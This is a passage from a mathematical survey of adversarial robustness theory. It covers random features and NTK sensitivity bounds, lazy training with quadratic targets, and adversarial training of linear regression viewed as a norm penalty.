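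His proof lists functions instead of weights. The slope of a ReLU network jumps where a neuron switches on. At most points on that boundary, no other neuron switches, so nothing cancels the jump. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot jump by more than 2L, so any network with Lipschitz constant at most L can be rewritten with bounded weights, however large the original ones were. Smooth activations have no such jumps, and the conjecture remains partly open for them.

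*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption for inputs in a bounded region. According to Peter, its bound for polynomially bounded weights is of order √(n/p), without the factor d. The paper also gives a bound of order n^(1/d), which does not depend on p. This second bound becomes large only when n grows faster than exponentially in d. The training inputs then crowd together, and no number of parameters allows a robust fit.

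Peter shows that the rate √(nd/p) still holds when the inputs concentrate exponentially rather than as a Gaussian, provided p times a logarithm is at most 61n. For large d this limit is far below nd, so his result does not cover models large enough to be robust. He also proves versions for outputs with several coordinates, samples from a Markov chain and mixtures of unequal components. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar requirement for classifiers. A classifier that fits its training data with far fewer than nd parameters must have either a steep score function or low confidence in its predictions.

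### Random features stay sensitive at every width

Bombari and colleagues ask when enough parameters are also sufficient, for the function that training actually selects. In a random features model this is the minimum-norm interpolator. They prove that its sensitivity at a fresh input, ‖x‖·‖∇f(x)‖, is at least of order n^(1/6) with high probability, if the activation has a nonzero average derivative, E[σ′(G)] ≠ 0. Integration by parts gives E[σ′(G)] = E[Gσ(G)] = μ₁, so the condition means that the activation has a linear part. The other assumptions are:

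- N grows faster than both n·log³n and d·log⁴d, while log⁸N grows more slowly than d.
- n·log³n grows more slowly than d^(3/2).
- The inputs have norm √d and mean zero, and they satisfy the same concentration property as in the law.
- The labels are any function of the input plus independent noise of fixed variance τ².
- The activation is nonlinear, and it and its first two derivatives are Lipschitz. This includes tanh and smoothed versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself.

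The bound does not depend on the number of features N. Once N exceeds nd, the universal law no longer rules out a bounded Lipschitz constant, but the sensitivity of these models still grows without limit as n and d increase.

The proof starts from the earlier bound on the effect of fitted noise, by which the sensitivity is at least (τ/2)·‖x‖·‖A(x)‖_F, where A(x) is the matrix that turns the labels into the gradient at x. To estimate A(x), Bombari and colleagues separate the effect of the test input from that of the kernel matrix. Let φ(x) be the vector of N features at x, ∇φ(x) its N × d matrix of derivatives, and Φ̃ the n × N matrix of training features minus their expected values. The interaction matrix is

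𝓘(x) = ∇φ(x)ᵀΦ̃ᵀ.

It has d rows and n columns. Apart from the centering and a factor of N, column i is the gradient of the kernel function K_N(xᵢ, ·) at x, so it measures how strongly training input xᵢ can contribute to the model's gradient at x.

Up to a smaller correction, ‖A(x)‖_F is at least ‖𝓘(x)‖_F divided by the largest eigenvalue of Φ̃Φ̃ᵀ. Bombari and colleagues prove that

‖𝓘(x)‖_F ≈ μ₁²·N·√(n/d).

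When n is at least of order d, the largest eigenvalue is at most of order Nn/d. The factor N cancels, so ‖A(x)‖_F is of order at least √(d/n) and the sensitivity is of order at least τd/√n. Since d grows faster than n^(2/3) by assumption, d/√n grows faster than n^(1/6). When n is smaller than d, the largest eigenvalue is of order N, and the same steps give τ√n, consistent with Dohmatob's bounds.

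The exponent 1/6 thus comes from the limit on n and does not describe how sensitivity changes with more data. At a fixed dimension, the bound τd/√n falls as n grows. Ordinary least squares has the same sensitivity to label noise. For n well above d, noise adds about τ²d/n to ‖θ‖², and multiplying the square root of this term by the input norm √d gives τd/√n. In this range, the theorem shows only that random features are at least as sensitive to noise as a linear fit.

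### The neural tangent kernel with an even activation

For the NTK, Bombari and colleagues subtract one network of N neurons from another with the same initial first-layer weights, so the initial output is zero. Only the first layers train, which gives p = 2Nd parameters. The activation must be even, meaning σ(−z) = σ(z), and have a Lipschitz derivative. Both z² and cos z meet these conditions. The inputs satisfy the same assumptions as before, and the labels have a typical size of 1, with or without noise. Nd only has to grow faster than n·log⁸n, so the number of parameters can exceed n by little more than a polylogarithmic factor, but N must be at most of order d.

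Under these conditions the sensitivity at a fresh input is at most of order

log N · (1 + √(n/N)) · √(n/N).

If n is also at most of order N, this simplifies to √(nd/p) up to the logarithm, which is the same rate as the lower bound in the universal law. The NTK model is then robust once p is somewhat above nd.

Bombari and colleagues regard this as a positive answer to the second conjecture of Bubeck and colleagues, for a slightly different notion of sensitivity. The difference is substantial, because the conjecture concerns the model's steepest point on the sphere, while the theorem covers a typical fresh input. A model could satisfy the theorem and still be much steeper near its training inputs.

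### Why the linear part matters

The infinite-width kernels show why an even activation lowers the sensitivity. The random features kernel and the NTK both have the form h(t) with t = ⟨x, x′⟩/d, and h′(0) equals μ₁² up to scaling. The kernel function centered on xᵢ has gradient h′(t)xᵢ/d at x, where t = ⟨xᵢ, x⟩/d has size about 1/√d for a new input x.

If μ₁ is not zero, h′(t) is close to the constant μ₁². For an even activation, μ₁ is zero and h′(t) is about h″(0)·t, which is smaller by a factor of order √d. This reduces each training input's contribution to the function's gradient by the same factor. For n up to order d, the sensitivity of an interpolator of noisy labels therefore falls from order √n to order √(n/d).

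The activation z² makes this concrete. Both of its kernels are a constant plus a multiple of t², and for balanced ±1 labels drawn at random the interpolator is approximately a constant plus

Σᵢ yᵢ·(⟨xᵢ, x⟩/d)².

Its root-mean-square sensitivity on fresh inputs is about 2√(n/d), or 1.3 for d = 1,000 and n = 400. Random features with tanh have μ₁ ≈ 0.61 and μ⋆² ≈ 0.03, so their kernel is almost linear. The earlier formula for pure-noise labels then gives a sensitivity of about 22.

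Adding neurons cannot lower the limit 2√(n/d), whereas the universal bound √(nd/p) goes to zero as p grows. This calculation suggests that the NTK model stops following the universal rate once N exceeds order d, although Bombari and colleagues describe their assumption that N is at most of order d as purely technical.

### Experiments with tanh and z²

Bombari and colleagues measured the sensitivity of both models on Gaussian inputs with d = 1,000 and n = 400, 800 and 1,600, averaging over 10 runs. In the random features model with tanh, the sensitivity leveled off as the number of features grew. With z², it was much lower and kept falling. The NTK model behaved the same way, and its plateau with tanh was about ten times the values with z². This gap is similar in size to the one calculated above.

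They repeated the measurements on two classes of MNIST and two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The choice of activation had a similar effect there, although real images may not satisfy the theorems' assumptions. The random features theorem also doesn't cover the experiments with z², because z² is not Lipschitz.

The plots show sensitivity, not test accuracy, so a low value could come from a model that has learned a smooth rule or from one that hardly responds to its input.

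### A robust interpolator predicts almost nothing

For inputs uniform on the sphere, the second explanation is correct because, by the Poincaré inequality, any function of bounded sensitivity is nearly constant when d is large. In the example with z², the output on fresh inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.03, although the training labels are all +1 or −1. With tanh, the standard deviation is about 0.69. The labels in this example are coin flips, so there is nothing to learn, but the inequality applies in the same way to labels that carry a signal.

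The even activation makes the problem worse for linear targets. Changing x to −x leaves every random feature σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) unchanged. The NTK features σ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)x are also unchanged, because σ′ and x both switch sign. The trained model therefore gives the same output at x and −x, so when the input distribution is symmetric, it is uncorrelated with any linear function. Its test error on a linear target is never below that of the zero predictor. The model could in principle learn a quadratic target, but a kernel method needs n of order d² for that. The NTK result matches the universal rate only for n up to order d, where the model can learn little more than a constant.

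Because of the same inequality, the random features theorem does not establish that random features are more fragile than an accurate model has to be. A linear function of variance 1 has a sensitivity of about √d, far above the n^(1/6) that the theorem guarantees, so any model that learns a fixed share of such a target counts as non-robust.

Bubeck and Sellke come close to this objection in a remark about Poincaré inequalities. They observe that an interpolator's variance and mean squared gradient can both be exponentially small. This happens for the network with one cap per training input. With d = 100, a fresh input falls into a given cap with probability below 10⁻³⁵, and the network outputs zero outside the caps. They conclude that the law must be about the largest gradient, because no such bound holds for an average. The law therefore gives no lower bound on the mean squared gradient,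 or on the adversarial risk at typical inputs when the attacker cannot reach the neighborhood of a training input.

The objection applies only if the data distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality as strong as the one for the sphere or for a Gaussian with equal variance in all d directions, and the target varies within that distribution. If the inputs instead form two clusters, one for each class, separated by a distance comparable to the length of an input, a function can be nearly constant on each cluster, correct on both, and still have bounded sensitivity. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem allows such mixtures if the number of clusters is small compared with n, so a fit of noisy labels with low sensitivity can also be accurate there. The concentration assumption of Bombari and colleagues excludes these mixtures.

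Bubeck and Sellke also expect the relevant dimension of images to be much smaller than the number of pixels. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In 10 dimensions, a linear function of variance 1 needs a sensitivity of only about 3, and the conflict between robustness and accuracy nearly disappears. But a smaller dimension also reduces the factor d in the law, which is the reason for using so many parameters.

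Bombari and colleagues justify requiring bounded sensitivity by considering attacks proportional to the length of the input. If the attack radius is instead fixed and inputs have length √d, an accurate linear function counts as robust, but the law weakens to a lower bound of √(n/p). This bound drops to order 1 with only about n parameters, no more than the model needs to fit the labels.

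## Lazy training and initialization with unlimited data

Label noise and scarce data cause much of the fragility described so far. Dohmatob and Bietti remove both by assuming unlimited data, and study how accuracy and robustness are related in that setting. Label noise then has no effect on the trained model, so only the target, the architecture and the training method matter.

### A quadratic target

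The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and the target is

f⋆(x) = xᵀBx − tr(B),

where B is a symmetric d × d matrix without negative eigenvalues. Subtracting the trace gives the target mean zero. The width N grows in proportion to the dimension, with N/d tending to ψ₁. Dohmatob and Bietti divide the test error by the zero predictor's error and the gradient energy by the target's own. The zero predictor then has test error 1 and energy 0, and the true function has test error 0 and energy 1.

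They compare random features and the NTK with a network whose first layer trains fully. All three can use the quadratic activation z², up to a constant, so each computes xᵀMx plus a constant, and they differ only in which matrices M they can reach. Such a function has variance 2‖M‖_F² and gradient energy 4‖M‖_F², where ‖M‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of M, so its gradient energy is always twice its variance.

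This fixes the relation between accuracy and energy. Least squares with unlimited data projects the target onto the functions that the model can represent. By Pythagoras, the variance of the fit and the remaining error add up to the variance of the target. Since energy is proportional to variance,

normalized test error + normalized gradient energy = 1.

The same rule holds for the fully trained network, although the functions it can represent do not form a linear space. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent with small steps brings the network to the best rank-N approximation of B, which keeps only the N largest eigenvalues.

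Suppose half of B's eigenvalues are 2 and half are 1. Their squares add up to 2.5d. A network of width d/2 keeps the eigenvalues equal to 2, whose squares add up to 2d, or 80% of the total. Its normalized gradient energy is therefore 0.8 and its test error 0.2.

### Random features and the NTK

The random features model cannot choose its directions. Let its first-layer weights be Gaussian with covariance matrix Γ, scaled so that tr(Γ) = 1. The alignment between weights and target is

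α = tr(BΓ) / (‖B‖_F‖Γ‖_F),

which is at most 1 and reaches 1 when Γ is proportional to B. With the activation z² − 1, the model's normalized gradient energy is

α²·s/(1 + s), where s = N‖Γ‖_F²,

and its test error is 1 minus this value. If the weights have no preferred direction, then Γ = I/d, s = ψ₁ and α² = tr(B)²/(d‖B‖_F²). This α² measures how equal the eigenvalues of B are. It is 0.9 in the example, so at width d/2 the energy is 0.3 and the test error 0.7. However wide the model becomes, its test error never falls below 1 − α² = 0.1.

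The NTK model does better. It can represent every quadratic form except the part of B that acts only on directions orthogonal to all N weight vectors. For N < d and weights without a preferred direction, its average test error is

(1 − ψ₁)² + ψ₁(1 − ψ₁)α²,

and it is zero once N reaches d. At width d/2, the example gives a test error of 0.475 and an energy of 0.525. The term with α² arises because a matrix close to the identity has most of its weight on the diagonal. Half of the diagonal falls into the missing block, compared with a quarter of all entries.

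These differences are larger when few directions matter. When a tenth of B's eigenvalues are 1, the rest are 0, and N = d/10, the fully trained network learns the target exactly and so has the same gradient energy. The test error is 0.82 for the NTK and 0.99 for random features with undirected weights. Making the covariance of the random weights proportional to B lowers the random features error to 0.5 and raises the gradient energy from 0.01 to 0.5. Dohmatob and Bietti likewise compare undirected and aligned weights in their simulations with d = 450. How well the weights match B therefore determines where a lazy model lies between the zero predictor and the true function.

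Two of their printed formulas give lower energies than the ones here. The NTK formula agrees only for α = 1 or N ≥ d, because its proof halves the part of B that connects the weight vectors' span with the orthogonal directions. The simplified formula for random features with quadratic activation is also too low at finite N/d, although the general theorem behind it gives the value above. For other activations, that theorem gives a sum of test error and energy that is only approximately 1 at finite width. For a centered ReLU with N = d and B proportional to the identity, the test error is 0.72 and the energy is 0.29.

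### Whether extra stability is robustness

Dohmatob and Bietti describe the relation as a tradeoff in which robustness can only worsen as test error improves. They call a model more robust than the target if it has less gradient energy. By this standard the zero predictor is the most robust model, so one should check whether lower energy means less damage under attack.

In the first example, we can calculate the adversarial risk at a fixed radius ε. If we scale the target to variance 1, the eigenvalues of B are of order 1/√d, so each model's curvature within the attack radius is negligible in high dimension. The error on a fresh input is nearly Gaussian, and the gradient norm is nearly constant. The closed form for linear models therefore applies, with the gradient norm in place of ‖θ‖. The true function has a gradient energy of 2 before normalization. The table gives the results for width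 d/2, with labels held fixed.

| Model | Test error | Gradient energy (normalized) | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.2 | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero predictor | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random features | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.93 | 1.37 |
| NTK | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Fully trained network | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| True function | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Among the three trained models, the one with the lowest gradient energy has the highest adversarial risk at both radii. Random features have lower adversarial risk than the fully trained network only at radii above about 0.78, where the zero predictor has lower risk than both. Random features are more stable because they leave most of the target unlearned, which causes errors even without an attack.

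If the label changes with the input, the tradeoff disappears. The attacker then exploits the gradient of the difference f⋆ − f. This difference is also a quadratic form, so its normalized gradient energy equals the test error. The more accurate model is therefore always more robust.

A predictor's test error and energy can sum to less than 1. Half the target, ½f⋆, has a test error of 0.25 and an energy of 0.25, both lower than those of the NTK model in the table. For any predictor, the triangle inequality only requires the square roots of the two quantities to sum to at least 1. The stricter relation, in which the quantities themselves sum to 1, holds because ordinary least squares has no penalty that shrinks its predictions. A ridge penalty does shrink them, and Dohmatob and Bietti find that increasing it lowers the gradient energy of random features toward zero.

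### The energy of the initial function

So far the lazy models started from a function that is zero everywhere. A network with random output weights starts instead from

f₀(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ⁰(⟨wⱼ, x⟩² − 1),

where the aⱼ⁰ are independent with mean zero and variance 1/N. Its gradient energy is the double sum of 4aⱼ⁰aₖ⁰⟨wⱼ, wₖ⟩² over all pairs of neurons. On average only the terms with j = k remain, and since the weight vectors have length close to 1, they add up to about 4. The target's energy is 4‖B‖_F², so the normalized energy of the untrained network is about

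1/‖B‖_F².

The untrained network's test error is about 1 + 1/‖B‖_F², since the initial function is unrelated to the target and adds its variance to the error. Full training removes this function, which lowers the gradient energy if the untrained network is steeper than the function it learns, and raises it otherwise.

The effect of initialization depends on the size of the initial function relative to the target. Dohmatob and Bietti illustrate this with d = 450 and two targets. The normalized initial energy is 1 for B = I/√d and 450 for B = I/d, which is a much smaller target. Multiplying the initial output weights by a factor c multiplies the energy by c², so halving the weights removes three quarters of the energy.

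How much of this energy survives lazy training depends on how long training runs. The NTK model can represent the initial function f₀, so training to the optimum with unlimited data cancels f₀ and gives the same result as starting from zero. Dohmatob and Bietti instead state a theorem in which the NTK model keeps all of the energy while its test error stays the same. Their proof computes the energy of the learned correction, which includes a copy of −f₀, without adding f₀ back. They report simulations that agree with the theorem. Exact least squares could not produce that agreement for the complete model, so they presumably measured only the correction or stopped training before f₀ was gone.

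Their analysis of random features avoids this problem. Training starts from the output weights a⁰ and pays a penalty λ on the squared distance from them, added to the expected squared error. If U is the matrix with entries E[σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)σ(⟨wₖ, x⟩)], the trained weights are

a = a_λ + λ(U + λI)⁻¹a⁰,

where a_λ is the ridge solution from a zero start. Without a penalty the second term vanishes. With a very large penalty, the model stays at its initial function. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, with the training time playing the role of 1/λ.

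For the quadratic activation nearly all eigenvalues of U are close to 2, so a fraction λ/(2 + λ) of the initial weights survives. This adds

(λ/(2 + λ))²/‖B‖_F²

to both the normalized test error and the normalized gradient energy. With ‖B‖_F = 1 and λ = 2, each rises by 0.25. A large initialization thus makes the model less accurate and steeper at the same time.

With finite data, part of the initial function can remain even when training reaches zero error. Gradient descent changes the output weights only within the span of the n training inputs' feature vectors, so the component of a⁰ orthogonal to that span stays the same. When N > n, on average a fraction 1 − n/N of ‖a⁰‖² remains, so wider networks keep more of the initial function. For N = 4n, the fraction is three quarters. Starting from the difference of two identical networks, as Bombari and colleagues did for the NTK, avoids this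 problem.

### Lazily trained classifiers

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, show how much damage a surviving initial function can do to a classifier. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ·max(⟨wⱼ, x⟩, 0),

with fixed random signs aⱼ, and it predicts the sign of f(x). The inputs have norm 1, and the first-layer weights start as standard Gaussian vectors. The lazy regime here means that no wⱼ ends up more than C₀/√N from its starting point, for some constant C₀.

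For any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere, with high probability over the initial weights, worst-case Euclidean perturbations of order 1/√d (up to logarithmic factors) produce errors on at least 90% of inputs. This holds for all networks in the lazy regime at once, so no training algorithm that stays in this regime can avoid it, including adversarial training. It also holds for any network whose weights are a positive multiple of weights in this regime, because rescaling the weights does not change the sign of f.

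The argument compares the size of the output with the size of its gradient:

- **Output.** The initial output is of order 1, because it is a sum of N random terms of size about 1/√N. Moving each weight vector by C₀/√N changes it by at most C₀.
- **Gradient.** About half the neurons are active at a given input, and each weight vector has a length of about √d. The initial gradient therefore has a norm of about √(d/2). Training adds only a constant directly and switches on or off at most a number of neurons of order √N, too few to change the gradient much.

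A step of order 1/√d along the gradient therefore changes the output by more than the output's magnitude and flips its sign. Wang and colleagues also show that the gradient changes little over this step, so the attacker needs only one.

For inputs of length √d, this perturbation has a fixed size. It would also flip many predictions of an accurate linear classifier if the inputs were spread evenly over the sphere. But the theorem applies to any distribution, including ones where a robust classifier exists. For example, if the two classes form tight clusters around a unit vector u and −u, the sign of ⟨u, x⟩ remains correct under perturbations of length up to almost 1. A lazily trained network is still vulnerable at radius 1/√d on these data.

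The lack of robustness comes from the initial function. If neurons start in pairs with equal weights wⱼ and opposite signs aⱼ, the initial output is zero for every x, and so is its gradient in x. Shifting each wⱼ by aⱼC₀u/√N then gives a function of about C₀⟨u, x⟩/2, which separates the clusters as robustly as ⟨u, x⟩ does. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the aⱼ are independent.

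The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no such width exists until d reaches about 3 million. The result is therefore asymptotic, and evidence for ordinary sizes has to come from experiments.

Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, on images reduced to 25 to 784 pixels. They stopped training once a weight vector reached the edge of the lazy regime. Every network had a test error below 1%. The smallest perturbation that flipped a prediction, relative to the input's norm, shrank roughly like 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, and the gradient norm grew roughly like √d.

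They then trained networks against attacks, projecting the weights back into the lazy regime after each step. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, the networks withstood perturbations up to about 5/√d, or 0.18 for full-size images, and their robust accuracy fell to zero just beyond that. With the radius fixed at 0.2, robust accuracy rose from near zero to 100% as C₀, the allowed weight movement, passed about 25. A rough calculation is consistent with this threshold. An attack of size 0.2 changes the initial function by up to 0.2·√(784/2), or about 4, and the learned part of the output has to outweigh this change. Weight movement can contribute at most C₀, and usually much less, so C₀ needs to be well above 4.

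### Width, depth and random perturbations

In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) reach a more favorable conclusion about lazy training, but they use perturbation stability, which concerns random rather than worst-case perturbations and is smaller for more stable networks. They also average over the random weights. Their inputs have norm 1, and the Euclidean radius ε is small.

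Their main theorem gives an upper bound for ReLU networks with L layers of weights and N neurons in each hidden layer. The table shows this bound divided by ε, up to constant factors, for a network with one output and three common choices of initial weight variance.

| Initialization | Variance in first, middle and last layers | Bound divided by ε |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/d, 1/N, 1/N | (√(L³N/d)·exp(−N/L³) + 1/√d)·2^(−(L−2)/2) |
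| He | 2/d, 2/N, 2/N | √(L³N/d)·exp(−N/L³) + 1/√d |
| NTK | 2/N, 2/N, 1 | √(L³N)·exp(−N/L³) + 1 |

As the width grows, each bound first rises, then falls and levels off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that width harms average robustness in underparameterized networks and helps in overparameterized ones. They suggest that this reconciles the law of robustness with earlier work on lazy training, which found that width makes networks less robust. But the bound peaks at N = L³/2 (4 neurons for two layers and 500 for ten) whatever the number of samples, so the peak is unrelated to the width at which a network can fit its training data. A rising upper bound also does not prove that the network becomes less stable.

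The effect of depth on the bound depends on the initialization. With LeCun weights, the bound for very wide networks falls by a factor of √2 with each added layer, so it is 16 times smaller with ten layers than with two. With the other two initializations, the bound grows polynomially with depth until the network is wide enough for the exponential term to vanish.

Most of this difference comes from the size of the output. A ReLU layer halves the average squared signal, and LeCun weights do not compensate, so the initial output also shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer. He weights do compensate, but their first layer is scaled for inputs of norm √d, so the initial output on inputs of norm 1 is about √(2/d). With NTK weights it is about 1. For wide networks, the bound divided by the typical initial output has the same order in all three cases.

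A network that has learned labels of size 1 cannot keep such a small output. By the Poincaré inequality, a function of variance 1 on the unit sphere has a root-mean-square gradient norm of at least √(d − 1). If the gradient norm varies little between inputs, this corresponds to a perturbation stability of about 0.8ε, which is consistent with the NTK bound. For wide networks, the LeCun and He bounds are of order ε/√d or less, so only a nearly constant function could satisfy them.

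The networks in Wang and colleagues' theorem have the same output scale as those with NTK weights, and a numerical example shows why the two results are compatible. For d = 784, the initial gradient norm is about 20, and a perturbation of size 1/√d is about 0.036. A random perturbation of this size changes the output by about 0.02, while the worst one changes it by about 0.7, as much as a typical initial output.

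## Adversarial training as a penalty on the norm

Most of the models so far learn from clean inputs, and any robustness they have is a by-product. Adversarial training aims for robustness directly. It minimizes the average training loss after each training input has moved, within a radius ε, to the point where its loss is largest:

(1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + δᵢ))².

The learner chooses this ε, which may differ from the radius of the attack the model later faces. When they differ, ε_test denotes the radius of the later attack.

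### From perturbed inputs to a norm penalty

For a linear model, the closed form for the worst loss applies to every training example separately. Adversarial training therefore minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_*)²,

where ‖θ‖_* is the dual norm of the attack, ‖θ‖ for Euclidean attacks and ‖θ‖₁ for coordinatewise ones. The inner maximization is gone, and each residual instead grows by ε times the norm of the weights. The absolute residual and the norm are both convex in θ and never negative, so the squared sum is convex too, and a standard solver finds the global minimum.

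Expanding the square gives

mean squared residual + 2ε‖θ‖_* · (mean absolute residual) + ε²‖θ‖_*².

Ridge regression and lasso penalize the norm with a fixed weight. Adversarial training differs in the middle term, which penalizes a large norm more heavily when the model fits badly.

In practice, adversarial training can give solutions very close to those of penalized regression. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues predicted disease progression in 442 diabetes patients from ten medical variables and traced how the weights change with the size of the penalty. Training against coordinatewise attacks set many weights exactly to zero, and the weights followed almost the same curves as in lasso. With Euclidean attacks, the curves were similar to those of ridge regression over much of the range.

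Adversarial training is exactly equivalent to lasso or ridge if all labels are positive, the inputs average to zero, and the weights are too small to change the sign of any residual. The mean absolute residual then equals the mean label, whatever θ is, so the penalty depends only on the norm, and some value of λ gives lasso or ridge the same solution. The equivalence is approximate for inputs distributed symmetrically around zero.

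The middle term also makes the radius easier to choose than lasso's penalty. To guarantee a small prediction error, lasso needs a penalty proportional to the noise level τ, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, the residuals in the middle term provide this factor. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, for inputs of bounded size, a radius of order √(log d/n), which doesn't depend on τ, gives an error bound of order τ‖β‖₁√(log d/n), the same as for a correctly tuned lasso. The square-root lasso, an older method that minimizes the root of the mean squared error plus an ℓ₁ penalty, can also be tuned without knowing τ.

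### Why weak attacks leave the interpolator in place

For a single training example with y = 1 and ‖x‖ = 1, the best θ has the form αx, and adversarial training minimizes |1 − α| + ε|α|. The minimum is at α = 1, an exact fit, for every ε below 1, and at α = 0 for every ε above 1. Ridge regression on the same example gives α = 1/(1 + λ), which decreases gradually as λ grows and stays strictly between 0 and 1 for every positive finite λ.

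The same mechanism works with n linearly independent inputs. Start from the minimum-norm interpolator, θ = Xᵀc with c = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and let the fit miss label i by a small amount t. With Euclidean attacks, the middle term of the loss rises by 2ε‖θ‖t/n. The norm of θ can fall by at most |cᵢ|t/‖θ‖, which saves 2ε²|cᵢ|t. The cost is proportional to ε and the saving to ε², so under a weak attack no label is worth missing. Comparing the two amounts gives the threshold of Ribeiro and colleagues: adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator exactly when

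ε ≤ ‖θ‖ / (n · maxᵢ|cᵢ|).

In ridge regression, missing a label by t adds only t² to the squared error and reduces the penalty by an amount proportional to λt, so any positive penalty moves the solution away from an exact fit. In simulations with n = 60 and d = 200, the training error of ridge regression fell steadily as the penalty shrank, while the training error of adversarial training dropped abruptly to numerical zero at the predicted radius.

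The threshold can exceed the radius at which a learner wants protection. In the earlier example of standard Gaussian inputs with d = 2n, ‖β‖ = 1 and τ² = 0.5, random matrix theory gives ‖θ‖ = 1 and coefficients cᵢ of typical size 1.22/n. For n = 1,000 the largest is usually about 3.4 times that size, so the threshold is about 0.24. Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 therefore returns the ordinary interpolator, whose adversarial risk at that radius is 1.93, worse than the zero predictor's 1.50. Its adversarial loss on the training set is only ε²‖θ‖² = 0.04. A learner who wants protection at radius 0.2 has to train at a larger radius. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise found experimentally that the best training radius is not always the test radius.

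Increasing n at a fixed ratio d/n lowers the threshold very slowly, because only the largest coefficient changes relative to the typical one. At n = 1 million, the threshold is still about 0.16. Changing the ratio has a larger effect. With n = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.03 at d = 1.1n, where the interpolator is very steep, and 0.87 at d = 10n.

Ribeiro and colleagues interpret the threshold's rise with d/n as a reason to expect more robust interpolators. They support this with a bound on how much an attack can raise the root-mean-square error. For an interpolator, the threshold cancels and the bound reduces to ε_test‖θ‖. The guarantee therefore depends on the norm, and a high threshold alone does not show that a model is robust.

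In their experiment on wheat genetics with 1,000 genetic markers, well-tuned lasso and adversarial training against coordinatewise attacks had clearly better ordinary accuracy than the interpolator with the smallest ‖θ‖₁. As the number of markers increased to as many as 16,000, the three methods became nearly equal.

Adversarial training produces the zero model when the attack radius ε used in training is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/Σᵢ|yᵢ|, where ‖Xᵀy‖ is measured in the norm of the attack. In the Gaussian example with d = 2n, this threshold is about 2.05.

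### The best predictor with unlimited data

With unlimited data, adversarial training minimizes the adversarial risk itself. For isotropic Gaussian inputs and Euclidean attacks, any component of θ orthogonal to β increases both the ordinary error and the norm, so the best predictor has the form c⟨β, x⟩. With ‖β‖ = 1, its adversarial risk is

τ² + (1 − c)² + ε²c² + 2√(2/π)·εc·√(τ² + (1 − c)²).

Shrinking c increases the error on clean data and reduces the attacker's leverage. The table gives the best c for τ² = 0.5.

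| ε | Best c | Its ordinary risk | Its adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of the true function (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 1.43 | 2.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 2.63 |

The best c reaches zero at a finite radius. At c = 0 the derivative of the risk with respect to c is −2 + 2√(2/π)·ε√(1 + τ²). Because the risk is convex in c, the zero predictor is optimal once this derivative is no longer negative, which means

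ε√(1 + τ²) ≥ √(π/2).

For τ² = 0.5, this condition is ε ≥ 1.02, and beyond that radius the best defense is to ignore the input and predict zero. In the finite-data example, training produced the zero model only at radius 2.05, so between 1.02 and 2.05 it produced a nonzero model that is worse than predicting zero.

Label noise is why even weak attacks shrink the predictor. With τ = 0, the risk has a kink at c = 1, and the true function remains exactly optimal up to ε = √(2/π), about 0.80. The best c then falls to 0.5 at ε = 1 and to zero at ε = √(π/2), about 1.25. The true function stays optimal under weak attacks for the same reason that there is an interpolation threshold, because when a model fits perfectly, the first bit of error raises the risk by an amount proportional to ε.

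The shrinkage is a ridge penalty in disguise. Let A = M/‖θ‖ be the ratio of the root-mean-square error to the norm of the weights. Setting the derivative of the adversarial risk to zero gives c = 1/(1 + μ), where μ is the penalty per sample, λ/n, with the value

μ = εA(ε + √(2/π)·A) / (A + √(2/π)·ε).

At ε = 0.5, μ = 0.56. For inputs with covariance matrix Σ, the best robust model is also a ridge solution, (Σ + μI)⁻¹Σβ. The penalty μ depends on A, which depends on this solution, so one has to solve for both together.

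The same structure appears during training. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyzes stochastic gradient descent that uses each Gaussian example once, with the number of steps proportional to d. Up to constants that do not depend on d, the risk evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty, where the penalty and learning rate both change with the ratio of ‖θ‖ to the square root of the risk. If the process converges, its limit solves the ridge problem with the final penalty. The changing penalty also makes optimization harder. Sabelli shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress toward the best robust model, whereas a constant rate can guarantee this for ordinary least squares without noise.

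### How finite data move the model off the optimal curve

The table above covers only the lowest adversarial risk for a fixed attack. Javanmard and colleagues find the lowest adversarial risk at each level of ordinary risk by minimizing weighted sums of the two. The solutions are again scaled-down copies of β. Varying the weight traces a curve of the best achievable pairs of risks, which no amount of data or computing power can improve.

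Their main example has equal signal and noise, which corresponds to ‖β‖ = 1 and τ² = 1, and a test radius of 0.5. Their formulas give these points on the curve:

| Scale c | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

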